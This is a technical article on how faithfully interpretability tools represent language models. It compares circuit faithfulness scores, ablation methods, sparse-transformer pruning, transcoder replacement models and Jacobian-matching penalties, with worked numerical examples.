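Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, give the common formula for a circuit's score. With m as the average logit difference, and "empty" as the model with every part ablated, it is

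score = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

For example, if the full model averages 3, the empty model 0.5 and the circuit 2.5, the score is 2 / 2.5 = 80%. The score is 0% if the circuit's average equals the empty model's and 100% if it equals the full model's, but it can also be negative or above 100%. Researchers call this score *faithfulness*, but it depends only on outputs, so it doesn't measure mechanistic faithfulness.

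### Why can a circuit score 100% and still disagree with the model?

The score uses averages, so a circuit can make up for wrong answers on some prompts by being overconfident on others. Suppose a model and three circuits complete five prompts, and the empty model averages 0. The numbers under each prompt are logit differences, so a negative number means the wrong name:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Score | Task loss | Agreement with model |
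|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 100% | 0.47 | 100% |
| Circuit A | 7 | 6 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 100% | 0.94 | 40% |
| Circuit B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 300% | 0.00 | 80% |
| Circuit C | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | 50% | 0.43 | 100% |

*Task loss* is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability of the correct name when only the two names are possible. A lower loss means better performance.

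Each circuit is the best by one measure. Circuit A matches the model's average logit difference but gives the model's answer on only two prompts. Circuit B does the task best and corrects the model's only mistake. Circuit C always gives the model's answer, including the wrong one, but by half the model's margin. Only agreement with the model's answers is fidelity in the sense used for extracted rules, while task loss is closer to accuracy.

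Zhang and colleagues tested circuits in a small transformer that completes *docstrings*, the notes that describe a Python function and its arguments. The model had to pick the next argument from 14 candidates, and was right on 6,464 of 10,000 prompts. A published circuit of eight heads scored 101.7% under mean ablation, but gave the same answer as the model on only about 62% of prompts (77.1% of those the model got right and 35.8% of those it got wrong).

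A circuit found by EAP-IG, an automated search method, scored only 65.1% on the same task, but it agreed with the model on about 67% of prompts and reproduced 69.4% of the model's mistakes. The usual score therefore ranks these two circuits in the wrong order for predicting the model's answers.

### Do circuits make the model's mistakes?

Zhang and colleagues found that most circuits reproduce the model's correct answers much better than its mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, the published circuit scored 95.6% and matched 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 15.2% of its mistakes.

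There are only two names to choose from, so when the circuit's answer differs from the model's wrong answer, the circuit must be correct. The circuit therefore corrected about 85% of the model's mistakes. Based on these figures, it was right on about 99.4% of prompts, compared with 99.1% for the full model. Zhou and Bewley warned against extracted rules that are more accurate than the network they came from, and this circuit has the same problem.

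Three automated methods produced circuits that reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the model's mistakes. All three were designed to match the model's full output distribution, and none used the correct answers. Aiming for fidelity is therefore not enough to ensure that a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes, perhaps because mistakes are so rare on this task that they barely affect an average.

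In a separate test with one of the methods, Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half of the total weight. Agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

The rarity of mistakes can't be the only reason circuits reproduce them less often than correct answers. Zhang and colleagues searched for the language model Gemma 2 2B's circuit for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model got 38% of the examples wrong, but a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers and only 54.4% of its mistakes.

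Another possible reason is that models often make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and then a small difference between the circuit and the model can change the answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with correct answers that the model preferred by a similar margin. For a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, matching the margins lowered agreement on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for mistakes. But for the published circuit in GPT-2 small, agreement was still 94.9% on correct answers and 14.8% on mistakes.

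That circuit seems to be missing parts that cause the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add to it, each at particular positions in the sentence. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of 225 new mistakes, up from 14.2%, and agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with a similar structure never reproduced more than 41.3% of the mistakes.

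They then studied the 137 mistakes that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. In prompts such as "gave a bone to", they replaced the information that the added heads took from "bone" with the corresponding information from "snack". Swaps like this restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 prompts. The object someone gives therefore affects which name GPT-2 small chooses, although it should not. The published circuit largely omits this influence, which may also be why uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found many of its worst failures on prompts about kisses and necklaces.

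### MIB's two scores

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals. One is to find parts that improve performance on a task. The other is to find every part with a measurable effect, including those that make performance worse.

They define a separate score for each goal. Both start with circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and use the normalised score of each. Plotting these scores against circuit size gives a curve:

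- The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, which represents the full model. Zero is best.

If circuits of every size scored 1.2, for example, CPR would be 1.2 and CMD would be 0.2. The extra 0.2 would improve the circuits' CPR but worsen their CMD.

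The two scores resemble Zhou's two goals for rule extraction. A circuit scores well on CPR if it does the task well, even if it outperforms the model, and scores well on CMD if it resembles the model. Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour.

But CMD is a weaker test than fidelity. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which also uses both scores, says CMD compares how strongly the circuits and the model favor the correct answer. Circuit A in the table matches the model perfectly on CMD but gives a different answer from the model's on three out of five prompts.

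CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, which are the easiest to understand. Half of the area comes from circuits with at least 50% of the edges, and only a tenth from circuits with fewer than 10%. Zhang and colleagues report a close to perfect CMD of 0.05 for Gemma on ARC-Challenge, but the circuit with 1% of the edges agreed with the model on only about 70% of the questions.

MIB also tests methods that locate intermediate values in a model, such as the 1 carried in an addition. These tests leave out every prompt the model gets wrong. Mueller and colleagues suggest a future version could cover the model's failures too.

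### How much does the choice of ablation matter?

A circuit's score can change greatly depending on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, without subtracting the difference that remains when the whole model is ablated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and got scores from below 0% to above 100%.

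Wang and colleagues mean-ablated whole nodes. Ablating edges instead of whole nodes gave much higher scores, while resample ablation and ablating at every position in the sentence each gave lower scores. Edges at specific positions best represent the circuit they proposed, but the median score for that version was well above 100%.

The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 50% and 300%, which average 175%. On the real prompts, Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores by averaging the percentages, and scores on a few single prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit does the task faithfully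 on average but fails to match the model on many individual prompts.

The replacement activations partly determine what task the circuit has to do. Averages over similar sentences preserve what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. Zeros remove this information too, so a circuit tested with zero ablation must include the parts that cause the model to output a name.

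Miller and colleagues confirmed this with a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program instead of training. The program calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces that information with an identical copy, so the edge seems unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it and the program fails. A circuit can therefore be correct with or without this edge, depending on the kind of ablation. When the search and the reference circuit used the same kind, all three search methods they tested found the correct circuit.

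Later studies have found similar effects:

- *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits that its authors had found with resample ablation. Under mean ablation, the accuracy of two docstring circuits was zero, while a third, in a different model, was still right 92% of the time.
- Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared keeping only a circuit's edges with keeping every edge that leaves its nodes. The second test is easier because it lets in edges that the search rejected, and it raised accuracy by up to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.
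- Mueller and colleagues tested all circuits with resample ablation. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, one search method had a CMD of 0.03 when it also used resample ablation and 0.29 when it used mean ablation. Random circuits had 0.75.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, switching from mean to resample ablation lowered the published circuit's score from 95.6% to 64.4%. But the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 15.2% to 40.6%. That rise isn't clearly an improvement, because agreement on correct answers fell from 99.5% to 91.2%, and a circuit that makes more mistakes will reproduce some of the model's mistakes by chance.

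Conclusions drawn from comparing circuits with each other also depend on the method. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared lists of the most important attention heads in two models. The lists overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but much less when ties were broken at random.

### Pruning sparse transformers to do a task

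Some researchers search directly for circuits that do a task well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each unit has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, each with two possible completions, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark.

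For each task, they *pruned* the model, removing as many nodes as possible. Their nodes are much smaller than attention heads and include single neurons. Every node has a switch, and the pruning program adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets how much size matters. Gao and colleagues mean-ablated the other nodes and looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct completion a probability of about 86%. Nothing in the formula compares the circuit's answers with the model's.

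At the same task loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall ability. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another records whether the mark is single or double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues also checked that these circuits are necessary for the model to do the task. When they ablated a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance dropped severely. This is evidence that the model uses those nodes, though it may use them differently from how the pruned circuit does.

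One circuit passed a stricter test. It determines how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the full model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake. This is better evidence that the circuit matches the model than a low task loss, because the circuit predicted how the model would fail on unfamiliar inputs.

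### Can pruning find a circuit that the model doesn't use?

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer transformers trained on simple English stories. Most of the main results held up. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and the circuits looked interpretable. But several tests suggested that the circuits didn't work the way the models did.

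In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". Drori made a nonsense version by changing the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, then pruned the same model again. A circuit of about 30 nodes gave these answers with over 95% accuracy. That is more than the roughly 10 nodes needed for the real task, but still few. The full model is unlikely to give the nonsense answers, so comparing its output with the circuit's would presumably have revealed the mismatch.

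Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. In one circuit for recognising questions, a node responded to questions and helped the pruned model choose between a question mark and a full stop. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. In a pronoun circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, whereas the same head focused on the name in the full model. The circuit still worked because the parts it kept responded strongly only to names.

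Drori's last test used prompts such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the next word should be "her". During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer every time:

- Choose the pronoun that matches the first person.
- Choose the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second person.

If both people are male, the first rule correctly gives "him" but the second gives "her". The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the two people's genders differed and 0.81 when they were the same, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits with a task loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders were the same.

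A fidelity check on the original prompts might not have caught this failure, because the two rules give the same answer whenever the genders differ. Similarly, rules about age and credit history gave the same answers for the bank's past applicants.

### Is the pruning at fault, or the sparse training?

Drori blames the pruning and says the results are little evidence of whether sparse training is promising. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives some separate support for sparse training, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models are individually interpretable, far more than in ordinary models.

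Gao and colleagues used mean ablation for the original circuits, but Drori switched to zero ablation early on because it usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, though the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. One commenter on Drori's post, apparently from the original team, was surprised by the difference in size because "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". The commenter also praised the evidence that nodes change their role.

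Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. Their circuits don't fully pass a stricter one, *causal scrubbing*, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from other inputs. They argue that mean ablation is still reasonable because unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help.

The nonsense task is evidence against relying on that argument. A pruning program tries many combinations of nodes and keeps whichever works, so it can find the unusual cases in which unnatural activations help. Another commenter on Drori's post similarly argues that the program can choose to remove nodes whose effects cancel out. That commenter suggests letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, so that a circuit passes only if it works for every choice the adversary finds.

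The rescaling step in each layer, called *layer normalisation*, may also make pruning too easy. Removing most nodes shrinks the activations, and the final rescaling amplifies whatever is left, so a few nodes can have an outsized effect on the answer. When Drori held the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. These circuits did better in one model but worse in another on prompts with two people of the same gender, so this change doesn't fully solve the problem.

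Drori proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to optimise it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Until someone does this, the sixteenfold difference applies to circuits that can do a task, which may be smaller than the parts the model uses to do it.

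## How closely do sparse replacement models match a language model's outputs?

Researchers have reported that replacement models choose the same next token as the original model 50% to 100% of the time. Much of that range comes from differences in test setup. A replacement model contains learned substitutes, usually for the MLPs, that approximate the original parts, whereas a circuit contains only the model's own parts.

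### What do the substitutes learn?

A sparse autoencoder only reconstructs its input activations, so it can show what a model represents at one point but not how the model computes it. A *transcoder* predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to minimise

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

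where x is the MLP's input, T(x) is the transcoder's prediction and zᵢ is the activation of feature i. The loss has the same two parts as a sparse autoencoder's, but here the reconstruction error is the difference between the MLP's output and the prediction. A higher λ gives fewer active features, which are easier to read but fit the MLP less well.

Transcoders also make it easier to trace how one feature affects another. If two features are at the same position in the text, the direct effect of the one in the earlier layer on the other is its activation multiplied by a number that is the same for every prompt. Researchers can calculate that number from the weights. They can also calculate which tokens activate a feature without running any text through the model. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to Polish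 surnames.

A *cross-layer transcoder* has features at every layer. Each feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The prediction for the fifth MLP, for example, adds up contributions from features in layers 1 to 5. In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders to minimise

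Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × w × a)

The first sum runs over layers, where y is an MLP's output and ŷ is the prediction. The second runs over features, where a is a feature's activation, w is the size of its outgoing weights and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the second sum than a moderately active one.

Neither loss depends on which token the model predicts, so researchers have to test predictions separately. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced one MLP at a time and measured how much the model's average next-token loss rose. They call this fidelity, but it is the difference between two scores on the task. As with the usual score for circuits, improvements on some prompts can cancel out worse results on others.

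### What happens when transcoders replace every MLP?

Anthropic's researchers built a full replacement model for a small 18-layer language model by keeping the original attention layers and replacing every MLP's output with a cross-layer transcoder's prediction. With their largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Replacements built from smaller cross-layer transcoders, or from separate transcoders for each layer, matched less often.

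The same transcoder looks much better if we compare activations. Its reconstruction error averaged about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. But a small error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the errors can build up across the model. The transcoder was also trained only on the original model's activations, so in the replacement model it receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

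### Which prompts did Anthropic use?

The 50% figure comes from a filtered set of prompts. Anthropic's researchers sampled text from the Pile, a public text collection, but kept only the tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Barez and colleagues describe the result as a match on "about 50% of prompts from the Pile", which could suggest that the prompts were typical.

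Fidelity and accuracy are equal on these prompts because the original model is always right, so the replacement model matches it exactly when the replacement is also right. Agreement on errors is undefined because the original model makes none.

A made-up example shows how much the filter could hide. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 tokens and its replacement agrees with it as follows:

| Original model's prediction | Tokens | Agreement |
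|---|---|---|
| Right, at least 80% confident | 400 | 95% |
| Right, less than 80% confident | 200 | 50% |
| Wrong | 400 | 30% |

Overall fidelity is 60%, but a test with Anthropic's filter would use only the middle row and give 50%. If agreement on the wrong predictions were 5% instead of 30%, overall fidelity would fall to 50%, but the filtered result would not change.

Anthropic's researchers excluded confident predictions to avoid "boring" tokens. These predictions are presumably the easiest to match, so excluding them probably makes the replacement model look worse than it would on ordinary text. The researchers also excluded the original model's mistakes, which may make the replacement look better. Zhang and colleagues found that circuits usually reproduce a model's mistakes less often than its correct answers, and replacement models could have the same weakness.

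### Why does a local replacement model always match?

Anthropic's researchers rarely use the full replacement model to explain a prompt. Instead, they build a *local replacement model* for that prompt alone. They run the original model once and record the reconstruction error of every MLP at every position. Then they add those errors back:

prediction + (MLP output − prediction) = MLP output

They also hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. This makes each feature's effect on the next linear, so the researchers can calculate it exactly.

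The local model's output is identical to the original's by construction. Even if every transcoder feature were zero, the outputs would match because the error terms would supply the MLPs' entire output. A 100% match on outputs is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything.

The match also holds only for the recorded prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. Suppose an MLP outputs 5 on one prompt and the transcoder predicts 3, so the recorded error is 2. On another prompt, the MLP outputs 9 and the transcoder predicts 4. Adding the recorded error gives 6, which is 3 too low.

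### How much of the match comes from features?

Since the local model's outputs can't show how good the features are, Anthropic's researchers measure how much of the computation passes through features instead of error terms. They draw an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each edge shows how strongly one node affects another. They ignore whether an effect is positive or negative, and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1.

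*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the two scores that they calculate from this graph:

- **Completeness** is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms, averaged over nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- **Replacement** is the share of influence on the output that travels all the way from the prompt's tokens through features, without starting at an error term.

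Anthropic's researchers give these scores for a representative prompt, using 10 million features of each kind:

| Substitute | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs are almost equally complete, but their replacement scores differ a lot, probably because paths through a cross-layer transcoder are shorter. If 80% of every node's input comes from features or tokens, completeness is 0.80 however long the paths are. But a path with two steps keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence, and a path with four steps keeps 41%.

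On another prompt, the researchers found an average path length of 2.3 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. This rough calculation suggests that the cross-layer transcoder's advantage comes mainly from skipping steps rather than from making smaller errors at each step. Skipping steps is an improvement only if the original model skips them too.

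People usually read a much smaller graph than the one these scores describe. The researchers remove the least influential nodes and count whatever they remove as error. For a prompt about an invented acronym, they report:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This is the same compromise as in rule extraction, where shorter rule lists match the network less well.

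Neither score measures fidelity. A completeness of 0.70 doesn't mean that the graph's features predict the model's next token 70% of the time, because the score is computed without running the model on those features alone. To measure how often the features reproduce the model's output, researchers have to remove the error terms and run the full replacement model.

### Can a substitute with larger errors match the outputs better?

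Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested whether transcoders are better than the MLP's own neurons. They kept only the most active neurons for each token, typically 32 to 128 per layer, and set the rest to zero. They then compared this pruned MLP with transcoders on two measures:

- **Reconstruction** compares the MLP's output with the substitute's. They used the share of the variation in the MLP's output that the substitute fails to reproduce, which is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for always guessing the average.
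- **Output match** compares the next-token predictions of the original and replacement models, using KL divergence.

On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons at first did badly on both measures. Their reconstruction error was above 1, so they did worse than guessing the average would. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map, a single table of weights that adjusts the pruned MLP's output. With the map, the neurons matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although their reconstruction error was still much higher.

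Both results can be true because the later layers don't use every part of an MLP's output equally. Suppose an MLP outputs the numbers 10 and 1, and the rest of the model ignores the first number:

| | First number | Second number | Squared error | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MLP | 10 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Substitute A | 10 | 0 | 1 | perhaps not |
| Substitute B | 6 | 1 | 16 | yes |

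Substitute B has sixteen times the squared error of substitute A, but all of its error is in a number that doesn't affect the model's predictions. Training would favour substitute A if the goal were to minimise reconstruction error, but substitute B if the goal were to match the model's predictions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found some direct evidence for this explanation. When they gave the neurons' substitute extra terms, such as a direct connection from the layer's input, its reconstruction improved but its KL divergence did not. They conclude that part of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That part could still matter on text unlike the web pages they tested on.

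The comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because the linear map was trained partly to reduce the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, while transcoders usually learn only to reconstruct activations. Giving transcoders a similar linear map and the same extra training would show how much of the neurons' lead comes from the neurons themselves.

The ranking also depends on which score is used. At 10 to 100 active features per token, one family of transcoders, Gemma Scope, had higher replacement scores than the pruned neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name, and prefer KL divergence because a replacement model should be able to explain the model's behaviour without error terms. Even reconstruction error and the graph scores can rank models differently. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context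 Attribution*, the autoencoder with the best completeness and replacement scores had a slightly higher reconstruction error than a standard one (0.167 against 0.162).

### What input should each substitute receive?

When researchers replace several MLPs at once, they have to decide what each substitute reads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compare three ways of running the test:

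- **Clean input:** every substitute reads the activations from the original model.
- **Error-propagating:** every substitute reads the activations in the replacement model, which include the errors of earlier substitutes.
- **Single layer:** researchers replace one MLP at a time and leave the others alone.

If every substitute copied its MLP perfectly, all three tests would give the same result. To see how far real substitutes fall short, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders for a four-layer model under each set of conditions. Unlike the usual method, their training compared the model's final predictions with the original's, using KL divergence. They then measured how much the replacement raised the model's loss on the next token. The results for per-layer transcoders were:

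| Training | Loss increase in the same test | Loss increase in a different test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean input) |
| Single layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four MLPs replaced) |

An increase of 0.18 in loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 16%, while an increase of 3 lowers it by 95%. The same transcoders can therefore do very well or very badly depending on the test. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

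Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the transcoders learn to compensate for each other's errors. Suppose the first MLP outputs 10 and the second doubles it to 20. If the first transcoder outputs only 8, the second can reach 20 by learning to multiply by 2.5. It then passes the error-propagating test, but outputs 25 when given the clean input of 10. A second transcoder that correctly doubles its input would pass the clean-input test but output 16 in the error-propagating one.

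A low score in the error-propagating test can therefore mean that the substitutes are poor or that good substitutes are receiving bad inputs, while a high score can mean that the substitutes are accurate or that their errors cancel out. Running all three tests helps separate these possibilities.

Anthropic's 50% match comes from a test in which each layer's errors carry into later layers, although the transcoder was trained on inputs without those errors. Anthropic's attribution graphs use error terms to keep such errors out of every layer's input. The test is therefore a harsh way to judge the features in those graphs, but it fairly measures whether the replacement model can run on its own.

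Bushnaq and colleagues propose a different kind of substitute, *parameter decomposition*, which splits each of the model's weight matrices into many simple pieces that add up to the original and finds the few that matter for each input. During training, the method removes different combinations of the other pieces, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. When they replaced only the MLPs, the loss rose by between 0.32 and 0.42 in all three tests. The best transcoders had a smaller increase in the test they were trained for, but none was as consistent across the three.

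Even an increase of about 0.3 in the loss means a model is much less capable. When Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to the attention layers as well and kept only the most important pieces, the loss rose from 2.71 to 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8% of its training. They cite a similar result for GPT-4, where replacing the activations at a single layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction left a model about as good as GPT-4 was after 10% of its training.

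These loss increases are differences in task performance, so they have the same weakness as Dunefsky and colleagues' measure.

### Does a 98.7% match show that replacement models have improved?

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report a much higher match rate than Anthropic's. They studied how language models manage a store of facts about a user, using transcoders for four Qwen-3 models. The replacement's top token matched the original's on 98.7% of prompts for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and on either 97.3% or 98.7% for each of the other three.

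Mao and colleagues used much narrower prompts than Anthropic did, with 50 for each of three steps: extracting a fact from a conversation, deciding what to do with it, and answering a question from memory. The score of 98.7% means that two of the 150 prompts didn't match. Every prompt ended with the beginning of a fixed line of code, which leaves few sensible ways to continue. In the second step, the instructions allow only four answers (add, update, delete or none). A replacement could do well on these prompts and still fail on half of a more varied set.

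A bigger problem is that Mao and colleagues don't specify whether the 98.7% test included error terms. The local replacement models they built to trace circuits did include them, which makes those models' outputs match the original's by construction. If the test included them too, the two mismatches could just be rounding errors, since the experiments used low-precision arithmetic. The average KL divergence of 0.0004 would fit that explanation, but it could also mean that the prompts were very easy.

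How closely the transcoders match the model's outputs affects one of the study's main conclusions. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models develop circuits for managing memories before circuits for the content. In the smallest model, removing the ten most important features for deciding what to do with a fact changed the probability of the model's answer by 0.26 more than removing random features. For extracting facts and answering questions, the difference was close to zero. Mao and colleagues cite the 98.7% match to rule out the possibility that the transcoders had missed the content circuits.

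But the smallest model still answered 34% of the questions correctly, so some part of it must handle content. That part could be the attention layers, which the study held fixed, or parts of the MLPs that the transcoders failed to capture. With error terms switched on, anything the transcoders missed would be in the error terms, so removing features would not affect it, and the outputs would match however much was missed. Repeating the test on the same 150 prompts without error terms would show whether the 98.7% match supports the conclusion.

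## Can a replacement model give the same outputs by a different computation?

A replacement model can match every output of the original and still reach those outputs differently, because there is usually more than one way to calculate the same result. Suppose program A adds two numbers and doubles the sum, while program B doubles each number and then adds. They return the same answer for every pair of numbers. Given 3 and 4, program A calculates 7 and then returns 14, and changing that 7 to 8 would change its answer to 16. Program B also returns 14, but it calculates 6 and 8 along the way and never calculates 7.

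Matching outputs, however many, therefore cannot establish mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the surrogate to follow the same internal steps as the target model. Testing unusual applicants could reveal that the bank's credit-history rule relied on the wrong input, but no input could reveal the difference between programs A and B. Researchers usually test mechanistic faithfulness with interventions, in which they change something inside both models and compare the effects.

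In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) traces the concern to the move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A transcoder is meant to show how an MLP computes its output, and it can get this wrong even if every feature is readable and the predictions are accurate.

One safeguard is that each transcoder has to predict the model's real activations after a single step of calculation, so it can't easily use a different method. Olah's analogy is that two sorting programs that had to hold the same data in memory after every step would probably be the same program.

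Training that compares only the final outputs removes this safeguard. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that dictionaries trained only this way route the computation differently from the model and vary with the random starting weights.

### A transcoder that memorises one example

Even with the safeguard, a transcoder can learn the wrong method. Olah's target model takes a list of numbers and replaces each with its absolute value, so −0.4 becomes 0.4. It uses two ReLU units for each number x:

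y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly these units. Olah then repeated one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this list and outputs the whole list at once. The target model has no such unit and processes the repeated list like any other.

The sparsity penalty explains the extra feature. Processing the repeated list the way the target does requires three active features, one for each 1, whereas memorising it requires only one. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether memorising features formed.

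Real language models very likely memorise some of their training data, so a faithful transcoder should have memorising features. Finding such a feature doesn't show whether the model memorised something or only the transcoder did.

### Comparing how outputs respond to inputs

Olah's proposed remedy uses the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the target model, each output depends only on its own input. Suppose that near the repeated list, the transcoder's memorising feature is the only active one, and that it outputs x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 in each of the first three positions:

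| First three inputs | Target's outputs | Transcoder's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

The target and the transcoder give the same outputs on the repeated list, but lowering one input changes one of the target's outputs and all three of the transcoder's. For these three positions, the target's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the transcoder's is all 1s.

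Olah adds a penalty for the mismatch to the transcoder's training:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. In the example it is 6, because six entries differ by 1, although the reconstruction error on the repeated list is zero. Calculating full Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so Olah multiplies both by a random list of numbers and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average. This amounts to changing the input slightly in a random direction and checking whether the outputs change in the same way.

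Adding the penalty removed the memorising feature, but the features for the three repeated inputs remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary, asks readers to treat it like results shared at a lab meeting, and describes two problems with the penalty.

A transcoder could keep its sparsity penalty low by using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so some penalties hardly register them, but they can still have a large effect on the Jacobian. Penalties that come closer to counting active features reduce the incentive to learn them.

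An exact match may also be undesirable. One feature might be spread over ten neurons that also serve other features. When the feature is active, the Jacobian contains one strong effect and nine weak ones that come from the neurons' other roles. Olah argues that a transcoder should ignore the weak effects.

### Do real transcoders match the Jacobian?

Shabalin and Piotrowski used cosine similarity to compare the Jacobians of MLPs in Gemma 3 4B with those of transcoders trained without Olah's penalty. Cosine similarity is 1 if two Jacobians are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. The transcoders scored only about 0.3. In the later layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons did as well or better.

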